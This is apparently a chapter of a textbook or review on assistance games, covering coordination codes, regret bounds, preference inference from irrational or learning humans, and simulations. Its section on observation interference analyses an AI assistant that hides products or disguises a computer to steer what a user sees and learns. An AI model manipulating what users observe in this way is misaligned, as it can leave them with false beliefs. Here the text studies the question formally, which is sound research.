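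### Why 63% is achievable

For free signals, the greedy method already guarantees 63%. Suppose the best code uses k responses. At any point, these k responses could together close the whole gap between the greedy code and the best one, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks the response that adds most, so it closes at least as much. After k picks, the gap is at most

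(1 − 1/k)^k

of the best code's value. That is a quarter for two buttons, and it rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. With two buttons the greedy method thus always achieves at least 75% of the best value. With the trays it achieved 83%.

This argument depends on diminishing returns. Tray B satisfies three wishes on its own but adds only one if the robot already has tray A. A function f on sets is *submodular* if adding x to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set within it:

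f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′) whenever S′ ⊆ S.

The value of assistance is submodular for every θ, even when rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. The human uses only the best pair on the list, so a new pair helps only by the amount it beats the previous best. Adding pairs to the list can never make its best pair worse, so a new pair helps a longer list no more than it would have helped the shorter one.

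When the human's actions affect the reward, the players have to choose pairs (a_H, a_A), with at most one pair for each human action. The allowed sets of pairs form a *partition matroid*. A matroid is a family of allowed sets in which every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, adding some new element from the larger set to the smaller one gives another allowed set. In a partition matroid, the elements fall into groups, and an allowed set can contain only a limited number from each group. In an assistance game, each group contains the pairs for one human action, and the limit is one. If one allowed set of pairs is larger than another, it must include a pair for a human action that the smaller set lacks, so that pair can be added to the smaller set.

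The greedy method has a weaker guarantee under this restriction. Suppose a woman who wants tea with milk can heat the water in a kettle or a saucepan, but a woman who wants tea with lemon has to use the kettle. The greedy method may first assign milk to the kettle. It then cannot assign lemon to the kettle, so it satisfies only one of the two wishes. Assigning lemon to the kettle and milk to the saucepan would have satisfied both.

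*Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023) provides a method that restores the 63% guarantee. The method first allows fractional choices, which makes the problem much easier, and then rounds them to a real code. In the tray game, it could assign half of tray B and half of tray C to each button. In the fractional problem, a wish's score is the sum of the fractions that satisfy it, up to 1. Each button adds half a point to each wish, so the total is 6.

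We can get a real code by picking a tray for each button at random, using the fractions as probabilities. Half the time the buttons get different trays and the code satisfies all six wishes, and otherwise they get the same tray and it satisfies three, so the average is 4.5, or 75% of the fractional total. If k buttons each contribute 1/k to a wish, this random rounding fails to satisfy it with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, the same expression as before. This even split is the worst case for a wish that earns a full point. The paper's rounding schemes are more elaborate but give the same guarantee of 1 − 1/e.

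The method also handles rewards between 0 and 1. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.4 and 1, the human's best available reward is 0.4 if some pair on the list earns at least 0.4, plus 0.6 if some pair earns 1. Each condition works like a wish that the code either satisfies or doesn't.

The 63% guarantee applies to the worst possible game, and many games allow much better results. It is also relative to the best code, not to an assistant that knows θ. For example, if a robot has to name one of eight wishes after seeing a person press one of three buttons, the best code is right in 3/8 of cases, and 63% of that is only about 24%.

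### Learning from repeated play

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who must learn a code while repeating the one-round game T times. Nature chooses the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, and θ can differ in every round. Both players see the reward after each round.

The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*. Write r_t(π_H, π_A) for the reward that a pair of policies would earn in round t. The regret is

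α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r_t(π_H, π_A) − (total reward the players earned).

The maximum is the reward the best fixed code would have earned in hindsight. The players have to match all of that reward if α = 1, but only about 63% of it if α = 1 − 1/e. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Playing many rounds does not let an efficient pair of learners beat the 63% limit. If it did, we could have them play the game built from a coverage problem, with preferences drawn at random for a moderate number of rounds, and check the codes they used. If some k sets cover everything, then with reasonable probability at least one of these codes would do better than any code could if no k sets came close to covering everything. The check would therefore distinguish the two cases, giving a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard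 problem. So the limit assumes that RP ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

A single planner that controls both players can use the method of Si Salem and colleagues to update its fractional choices after each round. This limits its regret against the 63% target to the order of M_H √(T log M_A). A human and an assistant who learn separately face a further problem.

### Six codes that work equally well

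Suppose there are three equally likely preferences and three buttons, and the robot has to name the preference. The human can assign a different button to each preference in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Each assignment gives a perfect code if the robot interprets it correctly, so no code is better than another.

If the two players each pick one of the six codes at random, they pick the same one a sixth of the time. Half the time their codes agree on just one preference, and a third of the time they agree on none, so the robot is always wrong. On average the robot gets one preference in three right, which is no better than guessing without any buttons. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives a similar example in which a human can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The players could settle on either of two interpretations of the buttons.

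Earlier research in game theory and evolutionary biology has studied how signalling codes arise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that this work usually doesn't establish how fast players settle on a code, or that they will reach the best one. In the three-state example from Donaldson and colleagues, for instance, two players could get stuck with a code worth 6 when another was worth 7.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose letting the human lead. She runs the planner that would control both players, giving it only the preferences she has had so far. In each round it recommends a pair of policies, π*_H and π*_A. She follows π*_H, while the assistant, which can't see the recommendation, follows its own policy, π_A. Because the planner searches for a good code for the pair and ignores what the assistant is currently doing, a bad π_A cannot keep her using a bad code.

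We can split the regret by adding and subtracting the reward that the recommended pair would have earned:

[α · (reward of best code) − (reward of π*_H, π*_A)] + [(reward of π*_H, π*_A) − (reward of π*_H, π_A)].

The left bracket is the planner's own regret. The right bracket is how much the players lose because the assistant doesn't yet know what the human's actions mean.

The assistant makes this easier by running a separate learning algorithm for each human action. After the woman presses the left button, for example, only the algorithm for that button chooses a response and learns from the reward. As long as she keeps the same policy, each button keeps its meaning, and the assistant can find the best response by trial and error. When she changes her policy, the assistant has to learn again, and a response that did badly before may become the right one. Its algorithms therefore never completely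 rule out any response.

Suppose her policy stays constant within each of p stretches of play. The assistant's loss compared with someone who always knew the best response to her current policy is then on the order of

M_H √(M_A · T · p · log(M_A T)).

If she never changes her policy, the bound grows roughly as √T. If she changes it every round, the bound grows at least as fast as T, so it guarantees nothing. She must therefore change her policy often enough to improve it but rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

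Two modifications make the planner more stable. Its optimization algorithm often keeps its current fractional solution instead of adjusting it slightly every round. The planner also draws the random numbers for rounding once, at the start, so the same fractional solution always produces the same code. The number of changes then grows only about as fast as √T. Putting p = √T into the formula gives √(T · √T) = T^(3/4), so the players' total regret grows at that rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

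### How fast is T^(3/4)?

If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret that grows as T^(3/4) reaches 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. To cut that loss per round to a tenth, the players need 10,000 times as many rounds. If regret grew as √T, they would lose 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds, and would need only 100 times as many rounds to cut that to a tenth.

The constants matter in practice. The main term of the bound is

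M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(M_A T),

multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. If that constant were 1, a woman with three buttons and a robot with three vessels would have to play more than a billion rounds before the bound fell below one point per round, and no pair can lose more than that anyway. Players may do much better than a worst-case bound, and the researchers say that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose. Still, the theorem is better evidence that separate learners can eventually coordinate than that a person and a household robot would do so within a lifetime.

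The rate can fall to √T, apart from logarithms, if the players agree on two things before the game. One is a dictionary for the announcements described earlier, which translates strings of human actions into assistant policies so that the assistant doesn't have to rediscover them by trial and error. The other is a random string of human actions that signals to the assistant that an announcement is coming.

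For 10,000 rounds and three buttons, the call sign is 17 presses long, and announcing a policy for three vessels takes another three. Each change of policy therefore takes the woman 20 rounds, during which her presses carry no information about her current wishes. The call sign has to be long enough that she is unlikely to produce it by accident. There are about 129 million strings of 17 presses, so the chance that the call sign appears in 10,000 ordinary rounds is less than 1 in 10,000. This holds only if nature fixes the preferences before the players draw the call sign.

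The loss from each announcement grows only with log T, and she makes on the order of √T of them, which gives the faster rate. With the unspecified constant again set to 1, the bound for three buttons and three vessels falls below one point per round after a little over five million rounds. However, the dictionary is itself a signalling code, so the players need one shared language to learn another faster. It is an open question whether they could achieve the same rate without any prior agreement.

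The researchers also prove that nobody can improve on √T if the goal is to match the best code in full. Their example gives the human only one action, so she can't signal at all, and the assistant has to guess a preference that is either 0 or 1. Each round, the preference is set by tossing a coin with a bias of 1/(2√T) towards one side. Over 10,000 rounds, always guessing the likelier side is right about 5,050 times, and always guessing the other side is right about 4,950 times. That difference of 100 is comparable to the random variation in 10,000 tosses, so the assistant can't reliably find out which side to choose. This example doesn't establish the same limit for the 63% target, because an assistant that guesses at random is right half the time, which is more than 63% of the best score.

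### When preferences depend on what the players have done

These guarantees assume that nature fixes all the preferences in advance. They can fail if it chooses each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a game with N ≥ 3 preferences and M_H = N − 1 free signals, in which the players earn a point whenever the assistant names the current preference.

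By the earlier counting argument, the best code in hindsight fails only on the rarest preference, so it is right at least (N − 1)T/N times.

While they are playing, the players can't do as well. Each may randomize, but given the history of the game, their random choices are independent. If the preference is θ, the assistant names it with probability

Σ_a P(human sends a | θ) · P(assistant answers θ | a).

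This is a weighted average of the probabilities that the assistant answers θ to the various signals. If the average is above 1/2, the assistant must answer θ to at least one signal a with probability above 1/2. The same signal cannot have two answers that each have probability above 1/2, since the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. With N − 1 signals, at most N − 1 preferences can therefore have a success rate above 1/2, so at least one of the N preferences has a success rate of 1/2 or less.

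Nature can work out which one it is from the history and the players' algorithms, and choose it. If it does so in every round, the players can expect at most T/2 points. Their regret for α = 1 is then at least

(N − 1)T/N − T/2 = (N − 2)T/(2N).

The loss per round is a sixth of a point for three preferences and approaches half a point as the number of preferences N grows. It does not shrink however long they play. If there are fewer signals (but at least two), nature can use the same strategy with only M_H + 1 of the preferences.

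Aiming for only 63% of the best code's reward doesn't always help. With N preferences, players using the same strategy would have to earn at least 0.632 · (N − 1)/N per round to reach that target. This is less than 1/2 for three or four preferences, so the argument doesn't rule out reaching the target, but it is more than 1/2 for five or more.

The proof also relies on the players' random choices being independent. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and both players can see a die that nature can't. They could use each roll to decide which preference to ignore in that round, and would then be right two thirds of the time whatever nature did.

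A person's wishes often depend on the past. For example, someone who had soup yesterday may want salad today. But a person has no reason to pick whatever the assistant is most likely to misunderstand. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of dependence, though ordinary patterns may be easier to handle.

### What the assistant learns from the reward

An assistant that sees the reward has an important advantage over the one in most of the earlier examples, which saw only the human's actions. In the game with three equally likely preferences, the human presses each button a third of the time under all six codes, so an assistant that saw only the presses could never learn which button means what. To learn the code, it has to see from the rewards which responses were right. Somebody has to supply this information, for example by telling the robot after each meal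 how good its help was.

If θ never changed, an assistant that saw the reward would hardly need a code, because it could try its responses one after another and keep the best. The model is therefore about learning a code for preferences that keep changing, whereas the assistant in a CIRL game has to learn a single fixed θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed preference to future work, along with games in which the assistant also has private information.

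The theorems also require more of the human than of the assistant. The assistant only has to know its own actions and see the rewards. The slower rate holds for any assistant algorithm that adapts to changes as fast as possible. The human has to know the reward function, remember her past preferences and run the planner, and the guarantee does not apply if she chooses her signals differently.

Players can also converge when only the human sees the reward, but the proof needs strong assumptions. In one version, the assistant uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it repeatedly draws a model of its surroundings at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that model were true. The human must eventually learn to act optimally given how the assistant behaves. The assistant must also be *teachable*, meaning that if it keeps misjudging the value of some policy by more than ε, the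 human keeps losing more than ε compared with her best course of action, so a human who acts optimally will correct it. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the probability approaches 1 that the players are close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain much by changing policy alone.

The proof relies heavily on the teachability assumption, which is that the human always has some way to correct a persistent mistake. This assumption can fail, such as when she has too few actions to express the correction. The result also gives no rate of convergence, and the equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, the two players who were stuck with a code worth 6 instead of 7 were already in a Nash equilibrium.

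## Humans who err, are still learning, or see only part of the situation

Every inference so far has used a rule connecting the human's preferences to her actions. She optimized exactly, followed a Boltzmann distribution with a known temperature, or used a code that the assistant knew or could learn from its score. An assistant that sees only her actions and has no such rule must infer the rule and the preferences together.

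The woman in the earlier example chose tea with milk three times as often as tea with lemon. An observer who doesn't know her temperature λ can't tell how strong her preference is, and if λ could also be negative, the observer can't tell which tea she prefers. At λ = −1, she tends to pick whatever she likes less, so the same 3-to-1 odds mean that lemon is worth 1.10 more to her than milk.

### One policy, every reward

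*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for a rule p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. An observer who knows the human's whole policy π still learns only that p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof uses a planner that ignores R and always returns π.

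Other planners cause the same trouble in a less contrived way. Write −p for the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A rational woman who loves tea and a perfectly anti-rational one who hates it therefore behave identically. The observer could use taxi days to tell the kitchen-lover from the study-lover because the observer knew how each would respond to the change. A second environment doesn't help here, because the anti-rational woman responds to every change exactly as the rational one does.

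Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how much reward a robot can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst loss possible. Suppose a robot must serve a person either tea or soup, each worth between −1 and 1. If it always serves tea, it may lose 2 points, the most possible, because the person may hate tea and love soup. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower one.

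### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running a planner on its reward is a short program that turns any compatible pair into π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Other short programs go the opposite way and turn π into a pair:

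- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- the negatives of that second planner and its reward

These pairs are hardly more complex than π, so they are among the simplest that fit. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

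The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the true pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the three above. A reasonable pair would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers sway what a person will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values vary even with the order of the questions. If the claim is false, the right pair may be among the simplest, but then its opposite will be too.

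Armstrong also presented the argument in a post on the forum LessWrong. According to an editor's note there, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive about the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models.

### Alice calls

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate the problem. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include a third king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can either fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money.

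She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. She also has two ways to estimate her chances:

| | Trusts the cards: she will probably win | Trusts Bob's confidence: she will probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls, which rules out two of the four combinations but neither of the goals. She acts rationally in all four, so to infer her goal from the call, the observer needs to know how she forms her beliefs. If the observer considers both goals equally likely and is 90% sure that she trusts the cards, it should be 90% sure that she wants the money. If it has no idea how she judges her chances, it learns nothing about her goal from the call.

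Observing more of Alice's behaviour would help in practice. If she had seen Bob's losing hand and still called, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree but say that we already make many assumptions when we read people this way. Here we assume that she has the same goal in both hands and pursues it competently.

### Replies to the theorem

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this shows that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they define what counts as approximately rational. The dispute is about how hard it is to give a machine these assumptions.

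A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it was fairly easy to rule out wrong accounts of what a person wants. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when the alternative was a stab in the gut. The anti-rational reading, in which people act against their preferences, implies that the commenter wanted the stabbing, which seems reason enough to discard that reading. "We have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from," the commenter wrote. Armstrong answered that each such rejection supplies at most one bit of information, that a great many wrong rewards remain, and that nobody has defined the natural assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) work.

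Another commenter proposed requiring the planner to be much better than chance at maximizing its reward. This eliminates the anti-rational pair, but not the pair in which the planner takes the largest immediate reward and the reward is 1 for whatever she does, since that planner maximizes its reward perfectly. A robot that adopted this reward would treat every mistake she made as what she wanted, and could never improve on what she would have done anyway. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that people's actions may be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, and under this proposal the robot would then infer that they want that future.

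With more specific assumptions, a robot can separate a preference from a habit. Suppose the woman who chooses milk by 3 to 1 has a habit of reaching for whichever carton is in front, and the milk is in front. Her log-odds of 1.10 are then the sum of the preference and the habit. If the robot swaps the cartons and her odds fall to 1 to 1, the preference minus the habit is zero, so each is worth 0.55. The robot can work this out only because it assumes that swapping the cartons reverses the effect of the habit and leaves the preference unchanged.

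Asking Alice about her preferences doesn't get around the theorem, because π covers everything she does, including her answers. Her internal workings could provide evidence that her behaviour doesn't, because her two ways of reaching a call correspond to different algorithms. Someone who could read these algorithms would see that one uses the cards and the other uses Bob's manner. But that person would have to know which variable stands for the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

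Armstrong gives an example in which even an agent's complete algorithm doesn't settle what it prefers. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may always want the first button pressed, with the switch overriding its will; it may always want the second pressed, with the switch freeing it; or the switch may change its tastes. A commenter objected that biology could settle the matter for a real creature by showing whether the switch damages it. That would require new evidence and the assumption that damage makes behaviour a worse guide to preferences.

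These replies show that a modest assumption can remove the most dangerous error, a robot pursuing the opposite of what someone wants. They don't refute the theorem, which is about inference with no assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to an assistant that sees its true score, as in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. But if a person has to report the score, the assistant must interpret her report like any other behaviour.

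### Helping someone who is still finding out

One way to be systematically wrong is to be still learning. Suppose the woman has bought several unfamiliar teas and doesn't know which she likes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation with a set of options, or arms, whose average rewards nobody knows at the start. Each round has three steps:

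1. The human suggests an arm, based on all the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls that arm or another one.
3. She sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward, which the robot does not see.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

If she already knows her tastes and merely slips at random, helping her is easy. The robot brews whichever tea she has asked for most often. Write f_i for the probability that she asks for tea i, μ_i for its average value, and a star for the best tea. The total expected regret, however long they play, is at most

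Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)².

If two teas are worth 0.8 and 0.5, and a woman asks for the better one 80% of the time, this comes to 1.5 points. Someone who has to learn the values from experience cannot do as well, because every learning strategy has some set of values for which its expected regret grows at least as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail if she is still learning which tea she prefers. Suppose a familiar tea is always worth 0.5, and each cup of a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. She tries the new tea first and from then on asks for whichever has the better average so far. With probability 0.3, the first cup is worth 0. She then asks for the familiar tea, the robot brews it (if it settles ties by her latest request), and she never asks for the new tea again, nor does the robot brew it. They lose 0.2 points on average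 every evening after that. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a greedy learner like her is paired with a robot that copies her most frequent choice.

A robot that knows she is learning can prevent this by sometimes brewing a tea she didn't ask for. Chan and colleagues show that this works if she suggests the arm with the best average so far strictly more often than any other. The robot makes up for her lack of exploration by trying every arm infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The rest of the time, it relies on her judgement and pulls the arm she has suggested most. Her averages converge to the true values, her suggestions converge to the best arm, and the average regret per round goes to zero.

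### Worse alone, better with help

Some people who learn badly are very easy to help. Suppose every cup is either good (1) or bad (0), and the woman follows a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*: after a good cup she asks for the same tea again, and after a bad one she asks for a different tea at random. Without help, she never settles on one tea. If one tea is good 80% of the time and the other 50%, in the long run she drinks the worse one on 2 evenings in 7 and loses an average of about 0.086 points per evening compared with always drinking the better one.

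But the robot can tell from her next request whether the last cup was good. It therefore has all the information she has and can run the best available learning algorithm in her place. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret any single learner could achieve. Someone who learns better alone, but whose requests reveal less about each cup, may do worse than this woman when both have a robot's help.

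Her requests work as a code that the robot has to know. The proof also relies on only two rewards being possible. If she rated each cup from 1 to 10, whether she stayed or shifted would no longer reveal the rating.

### What a learner's choices reveal

The robot in the bandit game is meant to help the human, and it influences what she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a predictor can infer about a learner's reward function if it only watches her and must produce a new estimate after each action. The answer depends on the kind of learner and on what counts as a good estimate.

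A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T. If the predictor only needs to name a good action, it can name the one she took last time. It then makes her mistakes one round late and loses at most

1 + f(T),

where f(T) is the bound on her own regret and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If her regret is at most 200 points after 10,000 evenings, the predictor's loss is at most 201. With several states it copies her last action in each state, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

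If the predictor has to estimate the rewards themselves, no algorithm works for every no-regret learner. Suppose one woman values milk at 1 and lemon at 0.9, another values milk at 1 and lemon at 0, and both choose milk from the first evening on. Neither has any regret. The predictor sees the same choices from both, so for at least one of them its estimate for lemon is wrong by an average of at least 0.45 per round, however long it watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The same is true if the predictor has to reproduce the probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person with the learner's rewards would choose. An assistant that watches a no-regret learner can therefore learn what to fetch from today's menu but still not know what to fetch when milk runs out.

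Their second kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of each reward, and her estimates converge to the true rewards. She keeps making mistakes, which continue to provide information. The predictor counts how often she has taken each action and infers the rewards from those frequencies, as the observer did with the menu of drinks. Her early, ill-informed choices make up a shrinking share of the count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for the largest error in the predictor's estimates, with one state or several. The predictor must know β and the sum of the rewards.

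For this learner, they do not establish how fast the predictor can learn to choose well, but they conjecture a loss on the order of β√(M_H T) when there is one state. A weaker guarantee follows in that case, because a predictor whose estimate of each option is off by at most e picks an option at most 2e worse than the best.

### Many demonstrators, none of them optimal

These results assume a particular kind of learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how bad each person's behaviour is. Several people demonstrate the same task with the same underlying reward, and the observer knows that demonstrator k loses at most ε_k compared with optimal behaviour. The observer keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

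Suppose a demonstrator takes milk 80% of the time and lemon 20%, and loses on average at most 0.08 points per choice compared with always taking the better option. If lemon were better by g, she would lose 0.8g, so g can be at most 0.1. If milk were better by g, she would lose 0.2g, so g can be at most 0.4. A second demonstrator takes milk 95% of the time and loses at most 0.01, so lemon can be better by at most about 0.011 and milk by at most 0.2. These tighter limits replace the first pair. The observer can calculate them without knowing why either demonstrator sometimes takes lemon.

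If the limits are correct, a new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards and never removes the true one. The researchers bound how badly truly optimal behaviour could do under any reward that remains. Let d list how often a demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and let d* be the same list for optimal behaviour. The bound is the smallest value of

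‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

over all the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them, where the first term adds up the differences in frequency. Demonstrators whose mistakes cancel out can therefore be as useful as one who is nearly perfect. A second theorem doesn't need their average to be close to optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would have lost more under it than her limit allows. Loose limits make this harder to satisfy.

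Methods that fit one reward to all the data can go wrong here because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. The researchers construct data for which their own bound is arbitrarily small, while a standard maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both stay wrong by a fixed amount.

The limits ε_k are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, because the observer cannot learn them from behaviour alone. In the example, they rule out a reversed preference. If milk is really better by 0.2, the first demonstrator would lose 0.16 under the opposite reward, which is twice her limit. The limits never rule out indifference, because a constant reward fits any behaviour here too, so the observer needs another rule to avoid choosing one.

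### When the assistant controls what she sees

A person may also choose badly because she sees only part of the situation, and an assistant can affect which part she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game so that each player receives private observations. An assistant's action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first, by blurring it or leaving something out, but not the reverse.

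Even an assistant that shares a person's goals can have reason to interfere with what she sees. Suppose she wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it can hide the versions that don't work, and she will pick a good one from the rest. Each act of hiding removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that avoids interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of its single actions.

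The assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. In another of their examples, a user picks one of two computers for a job, and later the assistant picks one for her. She cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Both computers in the first job are CPU machines, of different brands. Getting her favourite brand is worth 1 point, and getting the right type for the later job is worth 10. If she takes her favourite brand, the assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers. But it can make one of the two computers look like a GPU machine, so that her choice reveals the type she prefers.

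If her possible preferences are all equally likely, the expected points are:

| What the user does | What the assistant shows | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what looks best | The truth | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Takes what looks best | One computer disguised | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Uses her choice as a code | The truth | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Takes what looks best and states her preference | The truth | 1 | 10 | 11 |

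The disguise costs half a point on average, because she no longer chooses by brand, and gains five.

The third row shows why optimal play removes this reason to interfere. The human can signal her preference with a code, taking the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever is in front of her. In general, if the assistant has no private information and some optimal pair of policies involves interference, the assistant can switch to the more informative action, and the human can discard the extra information and act as before. The effect on the world and the reward stay the same. Emmons and colleagues consider a code like the one in the third row implausible for a real user, who would have to ignore her own preference between the two machines to follow it. They prove that in some games every optimal pair needs either a human who sacrifices immediate reward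 in this way or an assistant that interferes.

If the human and the assistant have a separate channel for messages that take no effort and can carry everything either of them privately knows, some optimal pair of strategies has her choosing what looks best to her and the assistant never interfering. The channel has to run both ways because the assistant may also have private information, as with the software versions. Real messages do take effort. In the table, stating her preference beats the disguise only if that effort takes away less than half a point.

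Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A user who doesn't know the policy would believe something false about the two computers.

### Less information for an unreliable chooser

An assistant can have reason to withhold information even when neither player has any secrets. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she earns

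4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928.

With the manual she earns

½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.862.

When she learns from the manual that little is at stake, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time, compared with 1.8% after reading the summary. This difference follows entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is harder to understand, but the formula has no term for difficulty.

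It also depends on how reliable she is. In this example the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Extra information provably never hurts a sufficiently unreliable Boltzmann chooser. When she is very reliable, it is provably better to withhold information that only tells her how much better the best option is. Information about which option is best is still worth giving her.

### Hiding products

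Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products both conveys information and destroys it. Each of five products is worth the sum of two values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human sees the first value of every product. The assistant sees the second value of some products and hides a fixed number of products, always those with the lowest expected second value. The human then makes a Boltzmann choice among the rest, based only on the values she sees.

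The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β from 0.01 to 100. At the two extremes, a human who chooses at random and one who never errs, we can calculate the average payoff exactly:

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 numbers | Perfect human, assistant sees 0 | Perfect human, assistant sees 2 | Perfect human, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
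| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations show the same pattern. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products and so make the choice for her, even though it sees only two numbers and she sees five. When she chooses well, it should hide a few products if it has private information and none otherwise. If the assistant has two private numbers and the human chooses perfectly, hiding products gains at most about 0.02 points, and hiding four loses 0.125.

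The human has no hidden preferences in this game, so the numbers apply only to an assistant that is passing on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues leave to future work experiments in which the assistant must interfere to learn the human's preferences.

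## What simulations show

Many assistance games are too large to solve by hand, so researchers simulate them. Because they choose the simulated human's preferences, they can check exactly how well the assistant has inferred those preferences.

### An expert and an instructor on the same map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran such a test in their 2016 paper. A human steers a robot around a grid, starting in the middle, while the robot records her path. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself for the same number of steps. The reward of each square depends on how close it is to 3 or 10 landmarks, whose positions the human and the robot both know. Each landmark has a weight between −1 and 1 that only the human knows, so some landmarks attract her and others repel her.

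The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the human chooses whole paths with Boltzmann probabilities. It looks for the weights under which her paths would, on average, have the same feature totals as the demonstration.

The researchers compared two simulated humans. The expert maximizes her own reward during the demonstration. In the illustrated example, she goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The instructive human follows the rule given earlier, giving up some reward to produce feature totals that lead the robot to the right weights. On the same map, she visits both areas of high reward, and the robot infers the rewards much more accurately.

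Each human demonstrated the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The researchers measured the result in three ways:

- the reward the robot loses by acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones (its regret)
- the difference between the paths a noisy agent would take under the inferred and the true weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence
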